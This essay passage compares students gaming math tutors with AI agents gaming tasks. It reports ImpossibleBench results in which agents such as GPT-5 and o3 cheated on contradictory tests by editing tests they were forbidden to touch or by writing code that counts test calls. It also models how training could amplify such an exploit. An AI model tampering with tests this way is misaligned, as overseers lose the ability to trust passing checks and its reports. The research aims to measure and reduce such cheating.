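The best experimental evidence on clearer lessons comes from *Math Content Readability, Student Reading Ability, and Behavior Associated with Gaming* (2025), by Khanna, Mathieu and colleagues at Carnegie Learning. The company makes MATHia, the current version of the Cognitive Tutor.

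Khanna and colleagues first ran a gaming detector on a year of records from 3,361 middle-school students in Massachusetts. It flagged 19% of students' work in lessons with a lot of reading and 15% in other lessons. In the reading lessons, students gamed more when the text was harder or less predictable, and less when it was longer. These results resemble the corrected pattern from 2009, in which students gamed less in lessons with more text and also less in lessons with none. The agreement makes the 2009 finding about text more credible than the rest of that year's list. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a longer problem may give readers context that helps them understand it.

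They then reanalyzed a randomized trial from 2022–23 in which the company had rewritten the word problems in a seventh-grade lesson for clarity. The analysis covered 8,036 students who completed either version. A model had predicted each student's reading ability from an introductory lesson, and the researchers treated the quarter with the lowest predictions as likely to have reading difficulties.

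Among the other students, the detector flagged 8.4% of work as gaming with the original text and 7.6% with the new text, a difference of 0.08 standard deviations. Students likely to have reading difficulties gamed as much as before, but they benefited most from the new text in other ways, mastering the material at a 13% higher rate and in 30% less time.

Less gaming therefore cannot explain why the struggling readers improved. Khanna and colleagues suggest these students may have been using the tutor's help strategically, in ways the detector misclassifies as gaming. The rewritten problems may also still have been hard enough that they turned to the hints. The improvement is less certain than a gain on a separate test would be, because the tutor's own estimates determined who had mastered the material.

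### A detector that adjusts for context

Huang and colleagues learned how misleading a raw count of gaming can be when they studied a tutor that taught students to write algebraic expressions for story problems. Some problems had students type expressions into a table or text box, while others used drop-down menus. The gaming detector looked for 13 patterns, such as three similar answers in a row in the same place, with the first two wrong.

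The detector flagged 18% of students' actions as gaming, compared with 3.5% and 6.8% in earlier studies of other mathematics tutors. In the original version of the lessons, students flagged more often tended to score higher on the post-test. The researchers traced this to the menu problems, which triggered the detector most often. These came late in the original version, so stronger students reached more of them.

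The adjusted detector, which the group introduced in 2022 in *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection*, separates the student from the format. In its simplest form:

log-odds of a flag = student's tendency + effect of the format

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). Adding the two effects on this scale keeps p between 0 and 1. The full model also accounts for the student's pre-test score and how much the student has practiced each format.

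The published estimates imply that the detector would flag an average student on about 3% of actions in tables, 11% in text boxes and 28% in one type of menu problem. In a lesson split evenly between tables and these menus, it would flag about 15% of the student's actions. If a designer cut the menus to a tenth of the lesson, the figure would fall to about 5%, even though the student was just as inclined to game.

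Something like this happened when the group compared its original tutor with a redesigned version in three experiments.

| Experiment | Actions on menu problems, original and redesigned | Unadjusted effect of the redesign on gaming | Adjusted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2019 | 38% and 44% | Up 2 percentage points | No significant difference |
| Spring 2020 | 31% and 6% | Down 9 percentage points | No significant difference |
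| Fall 2021 | 16% and 40% | No significant difference | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, the unadjusted count made the redesign look harmful, although students learned more with it. In the second, it made the redesign look like a remedy for gaming, although students learned about as much with either version.

Adjusting gaming scores for answer format can also hide a real effect. If a designer replaces menus because students guess from them, and students then guess less, the remedy has worked. The adjusted score would still show no change, because it compares students only with others using the same format. An evaluator needs the unadjusted count to measure how much gaming takes place and the adjusted score to tell whether students have become less inclined to game.

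Huang and colleagues suspect that some of the flagged menu actions were not gaming, because a student may learn from several quick wrong choices and the tutor's feedback on them. They also suggest that in a poorly designed lesson, students may game the tutor to get information they need for the task.

### AI tasks with no honest solution

An AI agent can also face a task whose design leaves it no good option. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) deliberately created such tasks by changing the tests for existing programming problems. In one, the instructions implied that a function should return 2 for a certain input, but the altered test required 3. The researchers told agents to put the instructions first, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

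On realistic tasks involving several files, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one test expected the wrong result and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems where one test expected the wrong result, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. Some agents edited the tests, although the researchers had forbidden it. Others wrote a function that counted how often the tests had called it, so it could return different outputs for the same input.

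These rates do not prove that impossible tasks provoke cheating, because Zhong and colleagues had no equally clear way to measure cheating on the solvable versions. They found that agents cheated somewhat more often when they could try again after failing, on average 38% of the time compared with 33%. Failing may have made the agents more likely to cheat, or they may have just had more chances to do it. Agents also cheat when an honest solution exists, as they did in Prasad and colleagues' data-analysis tasks.

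Clearer instructions reduced cheating much more on the short problems than on the larger tasks. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt. When the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test, the rate fell to 1%. OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the same strict prompt. On the larger tasks, a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

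### A way to report being stuck

Zhong and colleagues then let agents that found an error in the task submit a phrase asking for human help, which ended the task at once. On the larger tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The option slightly lowered performance on ordinary tasks.

The strict prompt had already told agents to stop if they found a flawed test, but the setup kept prompting them for another submission. The new option let them stop. Part of the improvement may have come from ending the run early, which left fewer chances to cheat. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may respond differently.

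Tutor problems can normally be solved honestly, but a particular student may be unable to do so, perhaps because they lack an earlier skill or cannot tell where the answer goes. One of the 79 features in the 2009 study was the share of steps on which students had to request a hint to find out what to do next. A student who requests a hint on such a step is doing what the lesson requires.

An "I'm stuck" button would be closer to the agents' way out than the hint button is. With the hint button, the student still has to enter an answer, and the last hint provides one to copy. The new button would set the problem aside without credit, alert the teacher and open a short lesson on the missing skill. The problem would come back later, so that students couldn't easily use the button to avoid work.

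The redesigned Kupei system already does part of this with its daily limit and required review. Li and colleagues hoped the 36-hour pause would also help students who were struggling rather than gaming. But the system determines when a student must stop, and the student cannot use it to report a confusing problem.

Students who avoid asking for hints might also avoid a button for reporting that they are stuck. If an agent reports a contradictory test, a programmer can correct the test, but a student may be stuck on a problem that is fine, and then someone has to teach the student. If many students press the button on the same step, however, the designer has good reason to check that step.

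### Leaving the exploit in place

A clearer lesson still has a hint button that students can use to copy answers, which is a reason to remove the exploit first. But removing hints also takes help from students who use them well. Zhong and colleagues found a similar tradeoff with AI agents. When they hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also did worse on ordinary tasks. Letting agents read but not change the tests restored their performance, though it left other ways to cheat.

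The argument for leaving the exploit in place is that fewer students may want to use it once they can follow the lesson. The readability trial supports this only modestly, since most of the gaming remained and struggling readers did not game less. But clearer text helped those readers in other ways without taking any help away, so a designer would have reason to rewrite a confusing lesson even if gaming stayed the same.

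Leaving a known exploit in place is riskier in AI training than in tutoring. Suppose a model exploits a faulty test in 1% of its attempts and always passes when it does, while its honest attempts pass half the time. If training is simplified so that each behavior becomes more common in proportion to its success rate, the odds of the exploit double every round. After seven rounds, the model would use it in 56% of attempts. Clearer instructions might lower the starting rate, but training would still reward the exploit whenever the model found it. Students can also form a habit of copying answers, but a student who understands the lesson may have little reason to start.
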